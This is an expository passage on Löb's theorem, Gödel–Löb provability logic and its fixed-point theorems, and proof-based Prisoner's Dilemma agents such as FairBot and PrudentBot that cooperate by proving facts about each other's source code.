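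Löb's paper includes a version of this argument in English. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." If B is true, then A is true. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. This argument "proves" every sentence because English lets us go from "A is true" to A without proof, whereas in PA we have to prove □φ → φ before we can use it. Löb also observed that the paradox doesn't use the word "not", so we can use it to test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no negation symbol.

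The converse of the theorem, that PA proves □φ → φ whenever it proves φ, is trivial. If PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, but PA proves it only for its own theorems.

PA can also prove the theorem about itself, as the single sentence

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Halbach and Visser derive this from the version we have just proved. Let χ be the whole sentence. Working in PA, we assume both □χ and □(□φ → φ). D3 gives □□(□φ → φ). From this and □χ, D2 gives □□φ. From □□φ and □(□φ → φ), D2 gives □φ. So PA proves □χ → χ, and by Löb's theorem it proves χ.

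### Consistency and Henkin's sentence

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking φ to be the contradiction ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves ⊥.

The earlier argument about 2 + 2 = 5 works for every sentence, so if PA is consistent, it can't prove any sentence to be unprovable in PA.

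Conversely, we can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ. But ¬□φ means that PA doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to PA + ¬φ being consistent. So PA + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, which also applies to this theory, PA + ¬φ is inconsistent, and hence PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. As we saw in the previous section, it implies that PA proves every sentence H for which it proves H ↔ □H.

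The agent at the start of this section therefore acts. Suppose we change its rule so that it refrains from acting exactly when PA proves that it refrains. If r stands for "the agent refrains", then r ↔ □r, so PA proves r and the agent refrains. Under each rule, the agent does what it seeks to prove it will do, even though both rules seem to allow either action. For agents with a search limit, we need a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

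### A logic for the box

The proof of Löb's theorem never looked inside the provability predicate. It used only the diagonal lemma, the three conditions and ordinary logic. We can therefore study such arguments in a small language that has propositional variables, the usual connectives and a box. Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, is the standard system for this. Its axioms are:

- all propositional tautologies
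- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

Its rules are modus ponens and the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A.

The last axiom is the formalised version of Löb's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on provability logic, its modal form first appeared in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

GL doesn't need D3 as an axiom, because we can derive it. Suppose A holds. If □(A ∧ □A) also holds, then so does □A, which together with A gives A ∧ □A. So A provably implies □(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A), and by necessitation and distribution, □A implies □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). The Löb axiom then gives □(A ∧ □A), from which □□A follows. Halbach and Visser credit this derivation to Dick de Jongh.

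GL does not contain □A → A. Adding it would make the system inconsistent, because □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, and therefore □(□⊥ → ⊥) would be one too. The Löb axiom would then give □⊥, and together with □⊥ → ⊥, this would give ⊥.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in this language. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its variables with sentences of arithmetic. No program can determine for every sentence of arithmetic whether PA proves it, but a program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula.

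### Why the box breaks the circle

A formula A(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p is inside a box. For example, ¬□p, □(p → q) and □p → q are all modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not. Two theorems hold for every modalized A(p):

- Existence: there is a formula H that doesn't contain p, and whose variables all occur in A(p), such that GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).
- Uniqueness: any two solutions of p ↔ A(p) are provably equivalent.

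De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved both independently in the mid-1970s, and Claudio Bernardi independently proved uniqueness. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* combines the two in one statement. If ⊡B abbreviates B ∧ □B and p is the only variable in A(p), then

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

In other words, the circular definition and the plain definition "p is H" are interchangeable.

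The proof of uniqueness is short, and it explains what the box does. Suppose PA proves both p ↔ A(p) and p′ ↔ A(p′). Reason in PA and assume □(p ↔ p′), meaning that the two solutions are provably equivalent. Then we can replace p with p′ inside any box. For example, D2 gives □p ↔ □p′ and □¬p ↔ □¬p′. (If p is inside two boxes, we first use D3 to get □□(p ↔ p′).) Since every p in A(p) is inside a box, A(p) ↔ A(p′), and therefore p ↔ p′. We have now proved

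PA ⊢ □(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′),

and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ p ↔ p′.

If p also occurred outside a box, the replacement would require p ↔ p′, which □(p ↔ p′) does not imply. The uniqueness argument fails at this step for the equation p ↔ p, which both 0 = 0 and 0 = 0′ satisfy even though they are not equivalent.

This argument covers all sentences of arithmetic, not only those that we can write with boxes. Barasz and colleagues point out that any two arithmetic sentences that satisfy the same modalized equation in PA are provably equivalent in PA.

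"Unique" only means unique up to provable equivalence, which is a coarse standard, since all of PA's theorems are provably equivalent to each other. Grabmayr and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, although every sentence that does is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

We can prove existence directly for equations of the form p ↔ □C(p). The solution is H = □C(⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology:

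- H implies □C(H). Assume H. Since H begins with a box, D3 gives □H. So H and ⊤ are provably equivalent, and we can replace ⊤ with H inside □C(⊤).
- □C(H) implies H. If H holds, then so does □H, so C(H) and C(⊤) are equivalent. PA therefore proves C(H) → (H → C(⊤)), and by D1 and D2 it proves □C(H) → □(H → C(⊤)). Since H is □C(⊤), the right-hand side is □(□C(⊤) → C(⊤)), and the Löb axiom gives □C(⊤), which is H.

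For p ↔ □p, this gives □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. An equation that doesn't begin with a box takes one more step. To solve p ↔ ¬□p, let r be □p. Then p is ¬r and r ↔ □¬r, so r is □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. Therefore p is ¬□⊥.

The theorems also hold for several equations at once, which we need when agents reason about each other. *A primer on provability logic* states this version, and a proof in its comments solves one equation for its variable, substitutes the result into the others and repeats, as in ordinary algebra.

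### Solving an equation by hand

There is an easier way to find the answer if the equation has no variables other than the ones we are solving for. Imagine worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each formula is true or false at each world. The connectives work as usual, and the box follows one rule:

□φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower worlds.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. We fill in the values from world 0 upward. For p ↔ ¬□p, the steps are:

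- World 0: □p is true, so p is false.
- World 1: p is false at world 0, so □p is false and p is true.
- World 2: p is still false at world 0, so □p is false and p is true.

The same happens at every higher world. The value that persists is "true", so p is true.

This procedure is not circular, because the value of p at a world depends only on p's values at lower worlds. It would fail at world 0 for p ↔ ¬p, because the value of p there would depend on itself.

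The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and so on. Our p is false only at world 0, so it is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

Here are the results for five equations. The last contains a second variable q, so its row shows the case where q is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false at all later worlds.

| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Answer | Value that persists |
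|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | F | T | T | T | ¬□⊥ | true |
| p ↔ □p | T | T | T | T | ⊤ | true |
| p ↔ □¬p | T | F | F | F | □⊥ | false |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | F | F | F | F | ⊥ | false |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | T | T | F | T | □q → q | true |

The top row contains Gödel's sentence, which is true and equivalent to the consistency of PA. The row for p ↔ □p contains Henkin's sentence.

Moving the negation inside the box gives p ↔ □¬p, which makes p equivalent to the claim that PA refutes p. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (Leach-Krouse, 2011) attributes this form to Jeroslow. If PA is sound, it can neither prove nor refute p, just like Gödel's sentence, but p is false. The next row has p ↔ ¬□¬p. Negating both sides gives ¬p ↔ □¬p, so ¬p is a Henkin sentence and PA proves it.

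The last equation defines the sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem, with q in place of φ. Whatever values q has, p is false only at the first world where q is false. Below that world, q is true, so p is true. At that world, □p is true and q is false, so p is false. Above that world, □p is false, so p is true. The formula □q → q has the same values, so L is equivalent to □φ → φ, the assumption of Löb's theorem.

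The method works because of a result that Krister Segerberg proved in 1971, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes. GL proves a formula exactly when it is true at every world of every finite tree, where a boxed formula is true at a world if the formula inside the box is true at all the worlds further along the branches. If a formula has no variables, its value at a world depends only on the length of the longest path onward from that world, so we can replace all the trees with a single line of numbered worlds. For formulas with variables, we still need the trees in general, because q could have different values on different branches. The argument about the last equation also works on trees if we apply it along each branch.

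We can also read from the table which theories prove the answer. PA proves a formula without variables if the formula is true at every world. PA+n proves it if it is true from world n onward, and refutes it if it is false from world n onward, because the axioms of PA+n rule out the lower worlds. So PA+1 proves Gödel's sentence, although PA doesn't. Every PA+n is sound if PA is, so the persisting value is the formula's actual truth value.

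We can solve several equations together in the same way. For example, suppose one agent acts exactly when PA proves that a second agent acts, and the second acts unless PA proves that the first does:

| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □q | T | F | F | F |
| q ↔ ¬□p | F | F | T | T |

So p is □⊥ and q is ¬□□⊥. The first agent doesn't act and the second does, but proving that the second acts requires PA+2.

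We can stop when two neighbouring worlds agree on every boxed formula in the equations. The values of the boxed formulas at one world determine their values at the next, so nothing changes from that point on. A repeated value of q is not enough, since in this example q has the same value at worlds 0 and 1 and then changes. The boxed formulas must eventually stop changing, because one that is false at some world stays false at all higher ones. With k different boxed formulas, all values are final by world k.

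The method also works for self-descriptions other than provability. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* calls a predicate self-fulfilling if every sentence that ascribes it to itself really has it, and gives "is decidable" as an example. The sentence "I am decidable" has the equation p ↔ (□p ∨ □¬p). At world 0, □p and □¬p are both true, so p is true. At every later world □p remains true, so p is true there as well. PA therefore proves p, which makes p decidable. The sentence "I am undecidable" has the equation p ↔ (¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p), which makes p false at every world. PA therefore refutes this sentence, so it is decidable.

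The answers don't seem to depend on a sentence referring to itself. Leach-Krouse replaces single self-referential sentences with infinite sequences modelled on Yablo's paradox, in which each sentence refers to the ones after it. The sequences based on Gödel's and Jeroslow's sentences are still undecidable, and the one based on Henkin's is still provable by Löb's theorem.

### What happens with a non-standard provability predicate

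All of this assumes that the box satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Kreisel, who answered Henkin's question in 1953, two years before Löb, did not require this. He accepted any formula P(x) as expressing provability if PA proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ. He constructed two such formulas, one with a provable sentence that ascribes P to its own code and the other with a refutable one. He concluded that the answer to Henkin's question depends on the formula used for provability.

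Henkin suggested simpler versions of both. For the provable version, let t be a term that denotes the code of the sentence t = t ∨ Prov(t), and let the predicate be x = t ∨ Prov(x). PA proves the sentence because it proves t = t, so Löb's theorem isn't needed. The refutable version uses the predicate Prov′(x) from the previous section, x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x), where t now denotes the code of t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t).

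We can work out where Prov′ goes wrong. Write □′φ for Prov′(⌜φ⌝), and let K be the sentence with code t, so that K is □′K. PA refutes K, so it proves □′K → K. If Löb's theorem held for □′, PA would prove K as well. The condition that fails is D2. Suppose PA proved

□′(0 = 0 → K) → (□′(0 = 0) → □′K).

PA proves □′(0 = 0) and refutes □′K, so it would prove ¬□′(0 = 0 → K). Since □ and □′ differ only on K, PA would also prove ¬□(0 = 0 → K). As we saw, if PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

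In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that Kreisel's predicates don't express provability. For example, the formula x = t ∨ Prov(x) expresses "x is provable or is equal to t", which is a different proposition from "x is provable" even though both are true of the same numbers. He thought a proper account would need a theory of what formulas express, but nobody supplied one. Löb avoided the problem because his theorem covers every predicate that satisfies the three conditions, even x = x, so he didn't have to decide which of these predicates really mean "provable".

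Kreisel later raised a related objection about weak theories such as Q, a fragment of arithmetic without induction. Q can't prove the derivability conditions for the usual provability predicate, so he argued that the usual consistency sentence doesn't express consistency in Q, although it may do so in PA. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) finds this unconvincing, because the sentence could keep the meaning it has in PA. But the important question for an agent that acts on proofs is whether its theory can carry out the steps of Löb's argument, and keeping the meaning from PA doesn't make those steps provable in Q.

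Rosser's predicate □ᴿ is a less artificial example. □ᴿφ holds when there is a proof of φ with no earlier proof of ¬φ. PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, so it proves □ᴿ⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥, and Löb's theorem fails for □ᴿ. The method of numbered worlds fails too, because it would give ¬□ᴿ⊥ as the solution of p ↔ ¬□ᴿp. PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, but if PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute any sentence that satisfies this equation.

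The solution may not be unique. David Guaspari and Solovay studied whether all solutions of Rosser's equation are equivalent, and Halbach and Visser summarise their answer as "it depends". Kreisel was never convinced. He had given the same answer to a question that Löb's conditions later settled, and he hoped that someone would find a missing natural condition for Rosser's predicate too.

Solomon Feferman's provability predicate is attractive for the same reason as Rosser's, because PA can prove that ⊥ doesn't satisfy it. A sentence φ satisfies it if φ follows from some consistent initial part of PA's list of axioms. If PA is consistent, the sentences that satisfy it are exactly PA's theorems. But Visser showed that Henkin's equation for this predicate has infinitely many solutions, no two of which are provably equivalent. So if an agent's rule is to act exactly when its action is provable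 in Feferman's sense, the rule doesn't settle what the agent does.

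## Agents that cooperate when they find a proof about each other

With the standard provability predicate, a rule that refers to its own agent only inside a box determines what the agent does. The fixed-point theorems also hold for systems of equations, so they apply to two agents whose rules refer to each other. Programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma can use such rules to cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, which CliqueBot can't do.

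### The game

Two players each submit a program. Each program reads the other's source code and returns C or D. These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The programs play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. CooperateBot returns C and DefectBot returns D, whatever code they read. Two DefectBots get 1 each, and we want a program that can get 2 without risking 0.

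Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players should cooperate in a single round, an idea Douglas Hofstadter later called superrationality. The argument is that two equally rational players in the same situation will decide alike, so each should choose the move that is better when both choose it. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial that being alike is enough for cooperation, and instead assume that each player can predict the other to some extent.

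They call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot is unexploitable, and so is CliqueBot.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If we write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot, the rule is

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot appears on the right-hand side, so its formula has to refer to its own code. This is where the diagonal lemma comes in. Let G(n, x) mean "PA proves the sentence that we get by substituting the number n into the formula with code x". The parametric diagonal lemma, with x as the parameter, gives a formula ψ(x) with

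PA ⊢ ∀x (ψ(x) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, x)).

This ψ is FairBot. If x is the code of an opponent X, the right-hand side states that PA proves X(ψ).

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots that cooperate with each other are therefore in equilibrium, since a player could get 3 only by defecting while the opponent's FairBot cooperates, which never happens.

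### Why two FairBots cooperate

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, asked what two programs would do if each searched through proofs up to an enormous length for one showing that both return the same value. His proof that they cooperate, which he posted on the forum's wiki, follows Löb's argument and adds a length limit at each step.

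Without length limits, the proof for FairBot is short. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, its action p satisfies p ↔ □p. This is Henkin's equation, so PA proves p. For two separately written FairBots, let A be the sentence that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the sentence that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
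| 1 | (A ↔ □B) ∧ (B ↔ □A) | definitions of the two programs |
| 2 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of both is a proof of each |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem on line 3 |

So PA proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot's condition therefore holds, and both cooperate.

One of Slepnev's readers argued in a comment that a simpler program, which returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, would fall into the same regress as a program that runs itself. But the simpler program only checks candidate proofs, and one of them is Löb's argument written out in full, so it finds a proof and returns 1.

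For the same reason, neither FairBot moves first. The proof of A ∧ B uses the text of both programs without assuming that either search has succeeded, so the programs can find the proof independently and in either order.

The uniqueness theorem rules out mutual defection, because PA proves both sentences in any pair that provably satisfies line 1. The equations alone don't rule it out, since both also hold if neither A nor B has a proof and both are false. The two outcomes also differ in what PA can prove. If PA proves that one FairBot cooperates, the other cooperates. But to prove that FairBot 1 defects, PA would have to prove ¬□B, and if PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

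The outcome depends on which action the programs look for a proof of, so Löb's theorem doesn't favour cooperation as such. Suppose two programs each defect exactly when PA proves that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. The same four-line proof, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that both defect.

This reversed rule is also unsafe, as its game against FairBot shows. Let p be "FairBot cooperates" and q be "the reversed program cooperates":

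| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □q | T | F | F | F |
| q ↔ ¬□¬p | F | T | T | T |

When FairBot plays the reversed program, FairBot defects and gets 3, while the reversed program cooperates and gets 0. The reversed program cooperates unless it finds a proof that FairBot defects. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, so FairBot can't find a proof that the reversed program cooperates, and it defects. PA can't prove that FairBot defects either, so the reversed program cooperates.

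### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues object to treating this as a virtue, because many things besides trusting agents behave like CooperateBot. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody thinks the person owes the virus anything in return. If we cared enough about the other party's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

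PrudentBot, or PB, cooperates with an opponent X exactly when two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves it from the assumption ¬□⊥. With DB for DefectBot, the rule is therefore

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, because its first condition is FairBot's.

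Its game against FairBot depends on what FairBot does against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves a falsehood, so FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, which is true only at world 0.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB(DB) | T | F | F | F |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) | T | T | T | T |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)) | T | T | T | T |
| PB(FB) | T | T | T | T |
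| FB(PB) | T | T | T | T |

FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test at every world, so PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). FairBot's own rule is FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These equations have the same form as those for two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other.

Against CooperateBot, or CB, the test fails:

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB(DB) | T | T | T | T |
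| ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB) | T | F | F | F |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)) | T | T | F | F |
| □CB(PB) | T | T | T | T |
| PB(CB) | T | T | F | F |

The value that persists is "false", so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. The table also shows that PA+2 proves this defection and PA+1 doesn't. PrudentBot defects because PA+1 has no proof of a certain false sentence, and proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent.

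Two PrudentBots also cooperate. Like FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, so each passes the other's test, and the equations are the same as for two FairBots.

### Why the test needs PA+1

Suppose we change PrudentBot so that it looks for both proofs in PA. Call this version V. Its rule is

V(X) ↔ □X(V) ∧ □¬X(DB).

Here is its game against itself:

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
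|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(DB) | T | F | F | F |
| ¬V(DB) | F | T | T | T |
| □¬V(DB) | T | F | F | F |
| V(V) | T | F | F | F |

V defects against its own copy. V defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that it has no such proof. In the table, ¬V(DB) is false at world 0, which makes □¬V(DB) false at every later world. V fails to cooperate with FairBot for the same reason. PrudentBot's test assumes ¬□⊥, which removes world 0 from consideration. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains intuitively that if PA were inconsistent, all these agents would cooperate with everyone, so proving that one of them doesn't cooperate requires assuming consistency.

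A theory stronger than PA+1 would also work, and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, this agent cooperates if and only if □□⊥ holds, which it does at worlds 0 and 1. PA+2 can prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can't, so PrudentBot defects against the agent. A PrudentBot that runs the test in PA+2 would cooperate with the agent and still be unexploitable, because the first condition hasn't changed.

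These are the row player's payoffs for the four agents so far:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against these opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than the other three. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) gives FairBot and PrudentBot as an example of a strong Nash equilibrium, in which the two players can't do better even by switching programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because both players gain by switching together from defection to cooperation.

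### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class. An agent X is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ and a formula φ, with all its variables inside boxes, such that for every opponent Z,

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

In other words, X chooses its action based on what PA can prove about its opponent's actions against X and against a fixed list of third parties. "Simpler" means lower in rank. An agent that consults no third parties has rank 0, and any other agent may consult only agents of lower rank than its own. If p stands for Z(X), then φ is ⊤ for CooperateBot, ⊥ for DefectBot and □p for FairBot. PrudentBot consults DefectBot, so it has rank 1. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses its title as the name for games between such agents.

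When two modal agents play, their rules give one equation for each agent's action. These equations may refer to games against third parties, which add their own equations. Each new game replaces one of the players with an agent of lower rank, so we eventually run out of new games. All the variables are inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem for several equations gives exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

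Rules without boxes don't guarantee a unique outcome. If two agents each copy the other's action, both rules reduce to p ↔ q, which is satisfied by mutual cooperation and by mutual defection. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Barasz and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which strategies depend directly on the opponent's output.

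According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), Benja Fallenstein found in December 2013 that the draft's uniqueness argument didn't adequately show that two modal agents' actions depend only on their formulas. He supplied a set of patches.

The equations don't refer to the programs' text, so the programming language and the Gödel numbering don't matter, as long as PA can prove that each program satisfies its equation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with CliqueBot. Howard wrote his CliqueBot in BASIC and McAfee specified his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. But a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one specified in recursion theory.

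Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories. Suppose FairBot 1 looks for proofs in PA + □⊥ and FairBot 2 looks for them in PA+1. These theories contradict each other, since one has □⊥ as an axiom and the other has ¬□⊥. But both prove everything that PA proves, and PA can verify this. So PA still proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. That proof also works in each FairBot's own theory, so both cooperate.

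FairBot 1 can be exploited because its theory, PA + □⊥, is unsound. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 0′ always defects if PA is consistent. But PA + □⊥ proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot 1 cooperates and gets 0.

CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. If PA proves, for every opponent, that agents Y and Z act alike, then every modal agent treats Y and Z the same way, because replacing a sentence inside a box with a provably equivalent one doesn't change φ's value. But CliqueBot cooperates with its own formula ψ(x) and defects against "ψ(x) and 0 = 0", which PA proves equivalent.

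A modal agent's rule may also mention the agent's own action, as long as it does so inside a box. Slepnev's program from 2010 has such a rule. Let p be its action and q its opponent's. Without length limits, its rule is

p ↔ □(p ↔ q).

In the previous section, we found that p ↔ □C(p) has the solution □C(⊤). For Slepnev's equation, this solution is □(⊤ ↔ q), which simplifies to □q, FairBot's rule. Against DefectBot, the equation becomes p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥, so the program defects. Without the box, the equation would be p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution. One commenter on Slepnev's post had met this objection to a similar rule of his own, which had no consistent answer against a rock that always defects.

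Oesterheld discusses another variant, which cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Its rule, p ↔ □(p → q), again has the solution □q, which is FairBot's condition, even though the variant's condition seems easier to satisfy.

Oesterheld also shows that proof-based agents can cooperate with one that uses simulation. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Two of these programs don't simulate each other forever, because eventually one of the simulated copies cooperates outright. PA can prove that if FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, so the two cooperate by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs a small change, since the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version only requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot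 with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with the ε-grounded program when θ is at most 1 − ε.

### Why PrudentBot has to ask about a third party

PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot makes its definition less tidy, but Barasz and colleagues prove that such a reference is necessary. No modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

Let X be a modal agent of rank 0, so that X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for every opponent Z. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. The proof goes as follows:

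1. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves X(FB), so PA ⊢ X(FB).
2. By the first derivability condition, PA ⊢ □X(FB).
3. FairBot's rule is FB(X) ↔ □X(FB), so PA ⊢ FB(X).
4. FB(X) is therefore provably equivalent to ⊤, and PA ⊢ X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤).
5. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA ⊢ X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤).
6. From lines 1, 4 and 5, PA ⊢ X(CB).

So X also cooperates with CooperateBot. The rule gives the same output for both opponents once PA has proved that each cooperates with X. The two opponents do treat some other agents differently, including DefectBot.

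### Why there is no obvious best agent

A best agent would do at least as well against every opponent as any other agent could. No such agent exists if opponents can be arbitrary programs. For any agent X, someone could write a program that defects against X and cooperates with every other agent. X gets at most 1 against this program, while any other agent that defects against it gets 3.

Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't help. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, so CooperateBot gets 2, and it defects against PrudentBot, so PrudentBot gets 1. CooperateBot scores higher because it makes a bad decision in another game, cooperating with DefectBot. More generally, according to Barasz and colleagues, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates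 with one and defects against the other.

We could set a lower standard and ask only that an agent make the right decision against each opponent, even if some other program punishes it for that. JustBot blocks this definition. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

JB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot obtains its own code by diagonalization, while JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code. Their rules have the same right-hand side, so they act the same way against every opponent. But JustBot ignores how an opponent treats JustBot, so the best response is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text does this and gets 3 from JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents must treat FairBot and JustBot alike.

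WaitFairBot shows that any modal agent can also fail to look far enough. There is one version for each number K. Write □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, and W for WaitFairBot with number K. Its rule is

W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)).

The first part of the rule is false at worlds 0 to K, so W defects against everyone there, as DefectBot does. The first part is true at all later worlds, so if PA is sound, W cooperates exactly when PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates.

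Now take any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues state that X can't achieve mutual cooperation with W if K is large enough. We can prove this using the numbered worlds:

1. From some world n onward, X(DB) is false. Choose K to be at least n.
2. The value of X(W) at world K depends only on what W does at lower worlds. There W acts exactly like DefectBot, so X(W) has the same value as X(DB), which is false.
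3. At world K, ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true and X(W) is false, so ¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W) is false.
4. The second part of W's rule is therefore false at every world above K, and W defects against X.

CooperateBot achieves mutual cooperation with every version of WaitFairBot, so it is possible to get 2 points against each one. But an agent must defect against DefectBot to avoid getting 0, and then it gets at most 1 against some version of WaitFairBot. The paper only outlines a proof. According to MIRI's history, Kenny Easwaran found a related claim harder to prove than expected, and LaVictoire removed the proof because it had grown too long for a minor result.

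Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a useful definition of the best agent. They suggest that rules with quantifiers over agents, such as "cooperate if some theory proves that this opponent is unexploitable and cooperates with me", might avoid these obstacles. They also consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody would expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally.

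### Perfect access to source code

Barasz and colleagues answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their most important reservation is that each program receives the other's real source code with perfect reliability. The proofs depend on this, because both start from the equations that the two programs satisfy. If a player could show one program and run another, it could show FairBot and run DefectBot. An honest FairBot would then cooperate and get 0. Even programs with length limits might need impossibly long computations.

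People can read each other only slightly in this sense, so the authors draw no direct conclusions about humans. They think governments and corporations may be closer to these agents, but they don't consider applying the theorems to them straightforward either. LaVictoire and colleagues add that even artificial agents would rarely have access to an opponent's source code, and they study such access as the limiting case of having some information about the other player.

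### The program that computes the games

Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that calculates what two modal agents do against each other. It uses the semantics behind the numbered worlds, so it doesn't have to search for proofs. The authors used it to check their paper's results. It can confirm the outcome of one game, such as PrudentBot against FairBot, but a theorem about all agents of rank 0 still needs a general proof.

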